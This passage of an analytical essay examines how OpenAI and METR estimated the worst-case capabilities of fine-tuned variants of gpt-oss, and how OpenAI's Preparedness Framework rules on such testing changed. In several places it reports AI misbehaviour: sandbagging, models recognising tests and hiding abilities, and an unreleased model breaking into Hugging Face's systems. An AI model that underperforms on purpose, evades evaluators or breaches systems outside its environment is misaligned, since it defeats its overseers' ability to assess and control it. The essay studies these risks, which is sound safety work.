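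OpenAI calculated confidence intervals for its cybersecurity results by repeatedly resampling the attempts at each challenge. The intervals therefore reflect chance variation between attempts, but not the effect of choosing other challenges or training again with a new random seed. OpenAI calls them 95 per cent intervals, but it describes taking the 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives a 90 per cent interval.

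### Where the estimate may be too low

OpenAI lists several reasons why it may not have reached the model's best performance. Its training sets were fairly small and covered some skills much better than others. The cybersecurity data had many cryptography challenges but no examples of real zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws still unknown to the software's maker. A variant trained on such data could be poor at finding new flaws in real software even if a better-trained one would be good at it.

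The scaffolds were simple too. OpenAI notes that other researchers had improved results with systems that track progress and pass parts of a task to other agents. Using specialised security software or combining several language models might also have helped.

Another possible source of improvement was further training on biology text. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved several other biology data sets. To see whether the halving mattered, it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data it had not halved. After the same training to remove refusals, the two models had similar biology scores. OpenAI took this as a sign that attackers may not gain much quickly by adding biology text. But the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the hazardous documents, and OpenAI accepts that putting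 them back might raise the scores further.

In the model card, OpenAI says the biology tests took place "under maximum elicitation conditions", but writes of the cybersecurity challenges that the results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". Recipes that OpenAI did not try might have scored higher, so it is safer to treat the results in both areas as lower bounds.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. It compared the biology variant with three Chinese models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The variant was generally the most capable, but on most tests at least one of the other models scored nearly as well. The clearest exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three, both before and after the extra training.

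OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models for biology or give them the same tools, and acknowledges that it therefore underestimated their worst-case capabilities. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it probably was, so the comparison errs towards overstating the danger it added. The study also does not show how dangerous the existing models could become. If the rivals' best variants were already close to High, a small increase in capability from gpt-oss could matter more than the same increase at a lower level.

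The comparison also depended on when it was made. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the project, after SecureBio had finished its analysis, and OpenAI concluded from its own follow-up tests that they were competitive with the variant. A few weeks earlier, DeepSeek R1 would have been the main model for comparison, and the case that gpt-oss added little would have been weaker. OpenAI warns that a series of open-weight releases, each slightly better than the last, could eventually reach High capability without any single release standing out.

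OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI writes in the paper that the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. In the abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, OpenAI replaces that statement with the conclusion that the net new harm from the release is limited.

Other teams can check the estimate by fine-tuning the released model and running the same tests. A clearly higher score would show that OpenAI's variant was not the best achievable. A lower score would show much less, because the other team might have used a worse training method. But outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison, because OpenAI had not published the Tacit Knowledge questions when it released the model. Small differences would also be hard to interpret because OpenAI started from a near-final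 checkpoint rather than the released one.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied AI agents' hacking ability, to review its method. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its public account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, but that it made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between an early draft of the paper and the published version, which concerned OpenAI's response to a request for clear criteria about its capability thresholds.

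The review covered the method, not the decision to release the model. METR saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments in light of the reviewers' comments. It accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, which would have excluded a long effort to collect better training examples.

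METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. It judged that OpenAI had implemented these five:

- check the ProtocolQA results more thoroughly
- train on biology data more like ProtocolQA
- show how scores change when the model has more computation at test time
- state the assumptions about the adversary's computing power, expertise and data
- separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability

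METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. A strong score on it could have decided whether a model reached the High threshold. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. METR counts the protocols with inserted errors as OpenAI's response to the request for more relevant training data.

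The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High and to justify them. METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA, but otherwise replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them in advance. Outsiders can therefore see that the variant was mostly below o3, and that OpenAI had placed o3 below High, but not how large the safety margin was. METR proposed that developers publish their thresholds, or at least share them with outside reviewers before testing.

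METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have incorporated nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's table lists only eight as implemented: five on elicitation, two on additional tests and one request for information. The ninth may be the partly addressed recommendation to clarify the criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented.

Another possible explanation is that METR may have taken the nine from the model card. There, OpenAI says it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. The card gives no separate total for METR. Either way, OpenAI adopted about half of METR's recommendations, including most of those on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests.

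OpenAI also explains why it rejected three urgent recommendations. One reviewer wanted all the tests to use a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts, but OpenAI expected little further gain from rerunning them. It also declined to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria or to estimate to what extent an open model could supply answers that closed models refuse to give. METR considered all six of its urgent requests at least partly met, so these three probably came from the other reviewers.

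### A start-up that retrains the model

METR also points out a case that its review did not cover. A biology start-up with more money than OpenAI's assumed adversary could retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and then release the new parameters for others to use, without intending any harm. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider whether builders with greater resources could make the model dangerous, deliberately or by accident.

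Such a company might also have better training resources than OpenAI had, including records of its own experiments and scientists who could check the model's answers. It would have no reason to remove the model's refusals, but someone who downloaded the retrained model could, and OpenAI's experiments suggest that removing refusals is easier than the retraining. That person would not need the start-up's budget or expertise.

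OpenAI recognises that training a model for ordinary science could also give it dangerous skills. However, its assumed adversary does all the additional training itself, on a seven-figure budget. In the start-up case, one builder pays for the expensive training and another uses the resulting model to cause harm. An estimate of achievable capability that counts only the second builder's spending would be too low.

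## What company policies and the law ask developers to test

OpenAI's written policy calls for testing fine-tuned versions of a model when the company plans to publish the model's parameters, as it did with gpt-oss. An earlier, broader version promised these tests whether or not OpenAI planned to publish the parameters. Adler had found no other company with such a commitment.

OpenAI's rule on fine-tuning is not evidence of what other developers require. OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's policy influenced its criteria for choosing which risks to track, but it mentions no such connection for the fine-tuning rule.

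### The promise of December 2023

The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in every area, once before adding safeguards and once after.

For the rating before safeguards, OpenAI wanted to measure the "worst known case" in each area. It committed to testing base models with carefully tailored prompts and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a way of using the model to cause harm, so these versions are task-specific variants with no safeguards, and a helpful-only model would not satisfy the wording.

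OpenAI also promised to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute combines the computation used in training with improvements in algorithms. Read literally, this schedule is very demanding. A thousandfold increase in effective compute is about ten doublings, so building one variant in each of four areas at every doubling would take about 40 variants. OpenAI didn't say how many variants it would build and may have intended a less demanding schedule.

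It is unclear whether OpenAI had to build more than one variant for each kind of misuse, since "versions" could also mean one for each. OpenAI also did not specify an attacker or a budget. The promise covers only the worst "known" case, which is the best score testers have found so far and can be well below what the model could achieve.

OpenAI expected its estimates to change as methods improved. In one example scenario, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique and now forecast that a model will reach critical risk in cybersecurity within six months, once its training finishes. OpenAI then stops training the model until safeguards can bring the risk down to high or below. A better fine-tuning method could presumably have had the same effect.

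The ratings before safeguards also determined how well OpenAI had to protect a model from theft. If a model was rated high, or OpenAI forecast that it would be, the company had to strengthen its security so that nobody could bypass the safeguards by stealing the parameters. It also couldn't release the model until safeguards brought the rating down to medium. A test on a fine-tuned variant could therefore change how OpenAI secured a model it never intended to publish.

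### The condition added in April 2025

In the second version, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI instead says the tests should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model to be released. Testers use the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. They also tailor the effort to the access they expect the adversary to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

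| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version to test | Base models with tailored prompts, and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question | A version with almost no refusals, the highest settings and the best available scaffolds, with fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |
| Whose resources the tester must match | Not stated | Those of the adversary in the threat model, given the expected access |
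| More than one variant per task | Not stated | Not stated |
| When to test | Before, during and after training, including after each doubling of effective compute | Before release, and at a chosen point in development if forecasts justify it |
| Testing after safeguards | Repeat the same tests | Assess each safeguard separately |

In its April 2025 text, OpenAI asks for tests of roughly a helpful-only model with a good scaffold if the model is closed. If the model is open-weight, OpenAI asks for fine-tuning but does not specify what the fine-tuning should achieve. Training a model to stop refusing counts as fine-tuning, so a developer could arguably comply without adding any skill at a dangerous task. With gpt-oss, OpenAI went further and trained for skill in biology and cybersecurity.

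The release of weights is only an example in the text, so the rule may also apply to closed models that customers can fine-tune through a service. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can make an existing assessment out of date. By the same reasoning, a test of a model that customers can fine-tune should include whatever fine-tuning the service allows, but OpenAI does not say this explicitly.

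Theft is harder to fit into the rule, because a thief could fine-tune a closed model even though OpenAI never meant to give anyone that access. Under the April 2025 policy, a model that reaches High must have stronger security. If a closed model would reach High only with fine-tuning, the ordinary test would not trigger the security controls meant to prevent its theft. The December 2023 promise avoided this problem, at least on paper, because OpenAI was to fine-tune the model before deciding how much security it needed.

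The instruction to match the adversary also doesn't specify who the adversary is. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Few novices could run a reinforcement learning project. For gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed a skilled builder with a seven-figure computing budget. That choice makes sense if the builder passes the finished variant to novices, but a tester who considered only novices could do much less fine-tuning and still claim to have followed the text.

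Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on tests, is another possible reason to fine-tune a closed model. OpenAI added it to a list of risks that need more research and suggested that testers could either use an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's true capability. Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations would suit the first response because it worked well on models that researchers had trained to underperform, but OpenAI does not require it by name.

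The newer text is more cautious in one respect. OpenAI now treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It also commits to account for that uncertainty, follow new elicitation techniques and repeat its evaluations as needed. It gives no figure for the safety margin this uncertainty should add.

### Models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself

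A footnote to the April 2025 policy covers models that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling an existing model. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.) If OpenAI has found that the original does not cross the High capability threshold, the new model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

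That is reasonable for a version fine-tuned to write in a different tone, but less reassuring for one trained in security work, where raising a dangerous capability is close to the purpose of the training. The exception might cover such a version, but only if someone already suspected a significant increase in capability, and the most direct way to find out is to test the model. Adler's complaint about untested in-house versions concerned models of this kind.

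OpenAI now sells a model of this general kind, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Safety* news page lists as announced on 5 November 2026. As with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the name doesn't establish whether the company fine-tuned the model separately or gave a general model looser safeguards. The footnote would not exempt GPT-6 Cyber if OpenAI built it from a model already rated High or Critical.

### Adler's complaint and OpenAI's account of the change

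Soon after OpenAI published the new condition, Adler wrote on X that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. He praised the update overall and wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether fine-tuned tests are necessary. His complaint was partly about openness, and he pointed to the difference between the new text and the promise of December 2023.

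The two texts support his main point. OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models generally, and now mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what to do when it releases the weights. Saying that OpenAI will fine-tune *only* in that case goes slightly beyond the wording, since testers could still choose to fine-tune other models, though they would no longer break an explicit promise by skipping it.

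The April 2025 version no longer includes OpenAI's general promise to fine-tune, but none of the twelve entries in OpenAI's list of changes mentions dropping or limiting the fine-tuned tests. In the closest entry, OpenAI says that the new version provides more detail on elicitation and makes clear that the company will consider a range of techniques. The new version is indeed more specific about refusals, settings, scaffolds and the adversary.

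OpenAI's faster release schedule may help explain the change. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says it was releasing improved models more often and wanted evaluations that could keep up. It therefore planned to run automated tests on most models and add slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts, when its Safety Advisory Group asked for more evidence. OpenAI does not connect this to fine-tuning, but building a new variant for every risk and every release would be hard to fit into a faster schedule.

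Around the same time, The Decoder, summarising the Financial Times, reported that GPT-4 had six months of safety testing, while testers of o3 had only days. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough and short of resources. Specialised misuse tests need custom data sets and fine-tuning, so they are among the first tests a team with a few days would struggle to do.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

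The second version also changed what OpenAI does after it adds safeguards. In December 2023, OpenAI planned to run the same evaluations on a model before and after adding safeguards, and to record both risk levels on a scorecard. That plan closely resembles the later proposal in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies publish both sets of results.

In April 2025, OpenAI's list of changes described part of that plan as "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". In a hypothetical example from the first version, a model completes some paid freelance jobs before safeguards are added and none afterwards. This result shows that the safeguards work on those requests, but not how long they would withstand someone determined to get around them.

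OpenAI now identifies how harm could occur, matches safeguards to each route to harm and measures how well they work. For refusals, testers might measure how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. For a system that monitors users, they might measure how often it catches harmful requests and how quickly staff respond. These measurements test a safeguard better than asking the original questions again.

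It doesn't replace the comparison requested in the 2025 proposal. A developer can publish both results and also test each safeguard separately. With an open-weight model, the result after safeguards loses most of its value at release, because other people can then remove the refusals.

### Tests not done and tests not reported

When a company reports no task-specific variant, outsiders can't tell whether it built one. OpenAI's policy only partly reduces this problem. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the capability evaluations in each area and its reasons for releasing the model, but it may redact or summarise the results to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to list the forms of elicitation it left out.

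OpenAI wrote that it had tested versions of GPT-4o, released in 2024, from before and after safeguards were added, using custom fine-tuning and prompts to bring out the model's capabilities. This confirms that OpenAI did some fine-tuning, but not that it built a variant for each kind of misuse, as it had promised to do five months earlier. Fine-tuning to remove refusals would also fit the description.

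Adler found no confirmation of the specialised tests in public reports, but OpenAI may have done them without reporting them. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI did not do these tests on its newer models. That account would be stronger evidence than a system card (the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks) that doesn't mention the tests, but it depends on what the newspaper's sources knew. The gpt-oss paper is the clearest case in which OpenAI reported building task-specific variants and gave their results.

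Independent checks could help separate the two cases. In its December 2023 policy, OpenAI said that qualified third parties would audit its scorecard evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group would decide how often. The April 2025 version provides for outside evaluation when OpenAI judges that a release warrants deeper testing and when such evaluation is available and feasible. An auditor under the earlier policy could have asked to see the fine-tuned versions.

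Whether testers fine-tuned a model matters less when the model scores high, as OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach that level. It concluded that Astra, "with the right tools and access", can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction at each stage. Further fine-tuning could make Astra more dangerous, but it couldn't raise the model's cybersecurity rating, because Critical is the highest level. In any area where a model falls short of a threshold, it still matters whether the testers fine-tuned it.

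### Legal requirements and the rewrite of 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices match emerging legal requirements. The announcement (OpenAI, 2026) names two sources of these requirements, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI does not say there whether testing fine-tuned models is one of those practices or is already expected under the law.

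The legal governance framework covers some risks that OpenAI had stopped tracking under its own policy. In April 2025 the company moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and classed nuclear and radiological threats as subjects for further research. The governance framework covers harmful manipulation and all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, presumably because the legal texts require it. A company's own testing policy can therefore cover fewer risks than the law requires it to address.

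OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes both events as signs of growing risk.

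Both events concern what a model can do while its developer is still training and testing it. So do the measures described in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI isolated its models from outside networks, added controls during reinforcement learning and built a monitoring system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. These measures address the risk that a model acts on its own. A company could greatly improve them without changing its protection against a person who gets hold of the model, which is the risk that testing a variant fine-tuned for misuse addresses.

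The new risk also makes fine-tuned variants more hazardous to test. A variant trained to be as good as possible at hacking is the kind of model a developer would least want to escape from a test environment, so the developer may need stricter containment to test it safely.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. When it rated Astra Critical in September 2026, its announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI added that it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

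The April 2025 Preparedness Framework appears to be OpenAI's latest published rule on when it has to fine-tune a model for a dangerous-capability test. The posts listed on OpenAI's safety news page from 7 October to 9 November 2026 do not include a new version. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors them in internal use and protects against misuse after release.

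## Whether testing one fine-tuned model is a useful standard

OpenAI's published rules have never stated how many fine-tuned variants its testers should build for each dangerous task. Whether one is enough depends on what the developer wants to prove. Testing one variant is a good way to discover that a model is dangerous, but a weaker way to show that it is safe. How strongly the test supports a claim of safety depends on who else might build a better variant.

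### The argument against, premise by premise

The case against relying on one variant runs as follows:

1. Variants of one starting model differ in how well they do a dangerous task.
2. Testers build only a few of them.
3. Someone who might cause harm could build a better one.
4. To rule out danger, a developer needs an upper bound on what such a person could achieve.
5. A low score from one variant therefore can't rule out danger.

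Variants differ, but the argument holds only if they differ by more than the distance between the test result and the threshold. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-32B's score on security exercises by about 10 points but did much less for gpt-oss. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports a much bigger jump. On CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 per cent of one class of memory flaw. In a new scaffold from Google's Project Naptime, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts.

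That jump shows how misleading a careless test can be, but it is little evidence of how much capability a careful test would miss. According to *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an online guide to good practice, the original test involved no elicitation, and Google's improvements were basic. The gain also came from the scaffold, not from fine-tuning.

Testers build few variants, but the quality of the search matters more than the number. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, one attempt with a better recipe was equivalent to about 59 attempts with the old one.

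Whether an outsider could build a better variant depends mainly on access, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that researchers have found some variants trained for malicious tasks. They put downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month. Few of those downloads will lead to a serious attempt to add dangerous capabilities, but a single successful builder could publish the resulting model for everyone else to use.

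Whether a developer needs an upper bound depends on what it wants to claim. Developers sometimes present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a sample claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". No number of fine-tuning runs could prove that. A more modest claim is that a stated group of attackers is unlikely to reach the threshold before a stated date. A low score from a fine-tuned model can support this claim if the developer also has evidence about the attackers.

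### When the testers are stronger than the attackers

The best argument for testing one fine-tuned model treats the testers as stand-ins for attackers. If the testers have more skill, better data and more resources than the attackers, the testers' best score is probably an approximate upper bound on what the attackers could achieve, even if the tested model isn't the best possible one. The developer then has to compare the testers with the attackers instead of trying every way of fine-tuning the model.

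Suppose a developer is worried about terrorists who work alone, and hires 100 full-time specialists to make the model as dangerous as possible. The team probably outnumbers all the likely terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. Both groups can read the latest research on fine-tuning.

OpenAI used similar reasoning for gpt-oss. Assembling some of its biology data took more expertise than a novice would likely have, and OpenAI argued that this helped it estimate an upper bound on how much the model could help novices.

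Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accept that tests can assess the risk of misuse if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, but they doubt that current testers are. Testers can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not match a state, and outsiders can hardly estimate a state's abilities because the relevant information is classified. A state may also have little reason to use a model for this work, since its own experts could often do it more easily than they could get a model to do it. Barnett and Thiergart expect that to change if a model offers abilities that people lack or lets attackers automate their work on a new scale.

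No developer can hire a team that outmatches the whole research community. A team that is stronger than attackers today may be weaker than attackers who use a method published next year. Defenders of the argument acknowledge this and suggest that developers forecast such improvements or repeat the tests as methods improve. Retesting protects against improved methods only while the developer can still restrict access to the model.

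One of many weaker teams can also get a better result than a stronger team, because each has its own chance of a lucky run. And attackers can use work they couldn't have done themselves, as in METR's example of the biology start-up. The developer should therefore compare its testers with everyone whose work an attacker could use.

### Whether fine-tuning brings out a model's ability

Even a very skilled team needs a training method that works on the model. There is good reason to trust supervised fine-tuning when the training examples are of the same kind as the test problems. Each example pushes the model directly towards the right answer, and the training also acts on any inclination to underperform, so the model can't simply choose to fail. To resist, it would have to understand and influence how training changes its parameters. Researchers who defend these tests expect that to remain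 very difficult until models are far beyond human ability. They trust reinforcement learning less because it can reward only what the model tries.

Other researchers worry more about ordinary failures. A model trained on human demonstrations learns human methods, which may not suit it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training an agent to imitate the experts might therefore remove a habit that helped it.

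Testers may also be unable to afford enough expert demonstrations, and some abilities may not come directly from training examples. For instance, a future model might learn to work with an unfamiliar system over several weeks, and testers might have no practical way to train it on tasks of that length. The experiments on password-locked models are encouraging, but they don't settle these doubts.

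Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have obtained a model's best performance. A model that can partly do several steps of a task might pick up the missing skills from information in its prompt. Testers also can't write demonstrations of a type of attack that nobody has thought of. These problems are less serious for misuse, since testers need to find only the abilities that people could bring out. But an AI system pursuing its own aims might use abilities that no tester had found, and Barnett and Thiergart think current methods can't robustly assess that risk.

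Their view of upper bounds also appears in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of several leading AI developers. It concludes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible case, and that established methods can't give high-confidence assurances about that worst case. It mentions helpful-only models, tools and small changes to a model's parameters as ways to reduce the underestimate, but not to remove it.

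### What a high score and a low score establish

If a fine-tuned variant scores above the threshold, the model can be trained to reach that level on the test, and testing more variants can't change that. The developer then knows it has to check whether the model had memorised the answers, whether the score was luck and whether the test represents the real task. Attackers may also lack the data or computing power to repeat the training.

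A low score is only as informative as the search behind it. Barnett and Thiergart write that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the model lacks it. That is right for a weak search but too pessimistic for a thorough one, as a simple calculation shows. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that attackers could build a variant above the threshold. Let *d* be the probability that the testers would find such a variant if attackers could build one. Ignoring false alarms, the probability that attackers could still do it after a low score is:

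*q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]*

Suppose *q* is 20 per cent (the numbers here are invented). If testers had a 30 per cent chance of finding a dangerous variant where one was possible, and they found none, the probability would fall to about 15 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance, it would fall to about 2.4 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, they would need about a 96 per cent chance. The same low score can therefore be much stronger evidence in one report than in another, depending on how thorough the search was.

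Nobody can measure *d* directly for a real dangerous task. Testers can estimate it from how often their methods recover hidden abilities in password-locked models, or from how often other teams have beaten their earlier scores. Both estimates depend on the new model resembling the old ones.

### METR's guidelines and the safety margin

Testers can also estimate the results of further work without doing all of it. METR (2024) suggests in its elicitation guidelines that they read the records of failed attempts and judge how easily someone could fix each failure. They practise on one set of tasks and keep another for the final test.

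METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and someone could easily fix it. For example, the model may have refused, or a software fault may have cut off its instructions. Testers can fix such a failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical concept, testers try to improve its understanding on the practice tasks but count any remaining failures in the final test. Some fixes help with one task but hurt on another. For instance, a model that checks every step may run out of its computing allowance on one task, but checking less could cause mistakes on others. Testers can fix these problems during the final test or try to train them away beforehand.

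Suppose a variant solves 35 of 100 problems, fails 10 because of refusals and formatting mistakes, and fails the other 55 for lack of skill. The testers would count the 10 as solved and record a score of 45. That score includes some of what a better variant could do, but not the skills that better training data would add. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses that it had not yet tested in a full evaluation. In the overview of its testing resources, it also warns that testers can overlook failures that someone could fix, or mistake real limits for fixable ones.

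METR also wants testers to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would then try to beat the score. The second team's attempt may be the most useful check for a developer relying on one variant, because it directly tests how good the search was. Agreement between the two teams is more convincing if the second doesn't start from the first team's data and methods.

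METR's (2024) companion protocol accounts for chance variation between attempts. If the developer's case depends on 95 per cent confidence that the model is below a threshold, the testers either repeat all the tasks until the confidence interval, corrected for stopping at a favourable moment, lies below the threshold, or treat the model as above it. The developer also has to adjust the score for future elicitation. If it plans to publish the parameters, the adjustment has to cover fine-tuning that others may do.

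There is no generally accepted size for this margin. A margin of 10 percentage points would have covered the gains from OpenAI's alternative methods on gpt-oss, but not the rise of at least 15.8 points that newer agents achieved in months on the *PostTrainBench* tasks. Points on one test aren't equivalent to points on another, so neither figure is a good general rule. A developer could instead fine-tune one of its older models with current methods and measure how far the score has risen since the original test.

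*Model evals for dangerous capabilities* accepts weak elicitation if the margin is large enough, but warns that the difference between decent and excellent elicitation can be large and unpredictable. It suggests retesting about every three months, depending on the rate of progress and the level of risk. More frequent testing allows a smaller margin because methods have less time to improve between tests.

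### The case for a helpful-only model

Testing a helpful-only model with good tools may already reveal most of the danger that a task-specific variant would. OpenAI found roughly this with gpt-oss in biology. Testers can also use the same helpful-only model for every kind of risk instead of training a new variant for each.

A more general argument also supports relying on the helpful-only model. A model may underperform because it refuses, avoids harmful tasks or imitates what a typical person would say. These habits tend to appear across many tasks, so general training to be helpful is likely to remove them. Deliberate underperformance on a few important tests could survive this training. If the developer can show that its model is very unlikely to underperform in this way, carefully prompting the helpful-only model should be enough to find the abilities it already has.

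For a closed model without a fine-tuning service, those may be the only abilities that matter unless the model is stolen. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate the most an attacker could get from the ordinary model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

It has become harder to assume that models don't underperform deliberately. Some recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, according to Bengio and colleagues. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found that a Claude 4.6 model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Recognising a test removes one obstacle to failing it on purpose, though a model that recognises a test won't necessarily do so. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners also found in their auditing exercise that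 a model trained not to refuse can still hide an ability.

The term "helpful-only" also covers models that still refuse requests to different degrees. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* notes that Anthropic reported testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not clearly define the phrase. A report that relies on a helpful-only model should give the model's refusal rate on the dangerous tasks themselves.

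### What a task-specific variant costs

A task-specific variant needs its own training data, a suitable training environment and enough expert time to judge whether the training is working. If testers match a builder's seven-figure computing budget in each of three risk areas, computing alone could cost several million dollars. METR designed its protocol so that a whole evaluation of autonomous abilities would cost a few million dollars and take a small team about a month. A large developer can afford this, but a month is a long delay if it releases improved models every few weeks. A developer that releases more often has more reason to fine-tune only when a cheaper test gives cause for concern.

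Building the variant also creates a hazard. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that just storing a powerful model's parameters can pose an unacceptable risk if thieves might take them, and that employees can misuse a model long before customers have access. A variant fine-tuned for attack would be especially valuable to a thief because the developer has already done the difficult part. Theft is even more serious under Barnett and Thiergart's condition, because the attackers would then have the model that was supposed to give the testers an advantage.

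The developer can reduce this risk by testing on isolated computers and deleting the parameters afterwards. It would then have to retrain the variant to check a disputed result or run a new test. It would also have to protect the recipe, because anyone with both the recipe and the starting model could rebuild the variant.

These costs are a reason to use task-specific variants selectively. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler proposes intermediate improvements for companies that aren't yet willing or able to test these variants.

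### When a developer already assumes that a model is dangerous

A more capable variant can't change a decision that the developer has already made on cautious assumptions. Bengio and colleagues report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a system that can carry out tasks with a computer, as having High capability in biology. Once a developer makes that assumption about a closed model, its case for safety rests on filters, monitoring and protection against theft.

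The capability gap then matters mainly for the next threshold. A developer that assumes a model is High may still need to show that it is below Critical, and could wrongly conclude that it is after testing a weak variant. Better capability estimates also help the developer decide how strong the safeguards should be. A safeguard that stops nine in ten misuse attempts may be adequate for a model that helps slightly, but not for one that could guide a novice through the whole task.

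For open-weight models, the gap matters at every threshold, because the developer can't rely on safeguards that it controls. Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily turn off external filters, and that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's built-in safeguards. Tamper-resistance techniques can make misuse harder but not impossible. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data may be harder to undo, especially when it removes the knowledge of a whole scientific field. Even then, the developer needs to fine-tune the finished model to find out how quickly someone could teach it the missing material.

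Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. A closed model with dangerous abilities is therefore an early warning that open-weight developers may soon have to make decisions about the same thresholds, and they cannot rely on a provider's monitoring.

### Five possible standards

The table compares five testing standards by what a result below the threshold would support. It assumes a well-designed test and competent testers.

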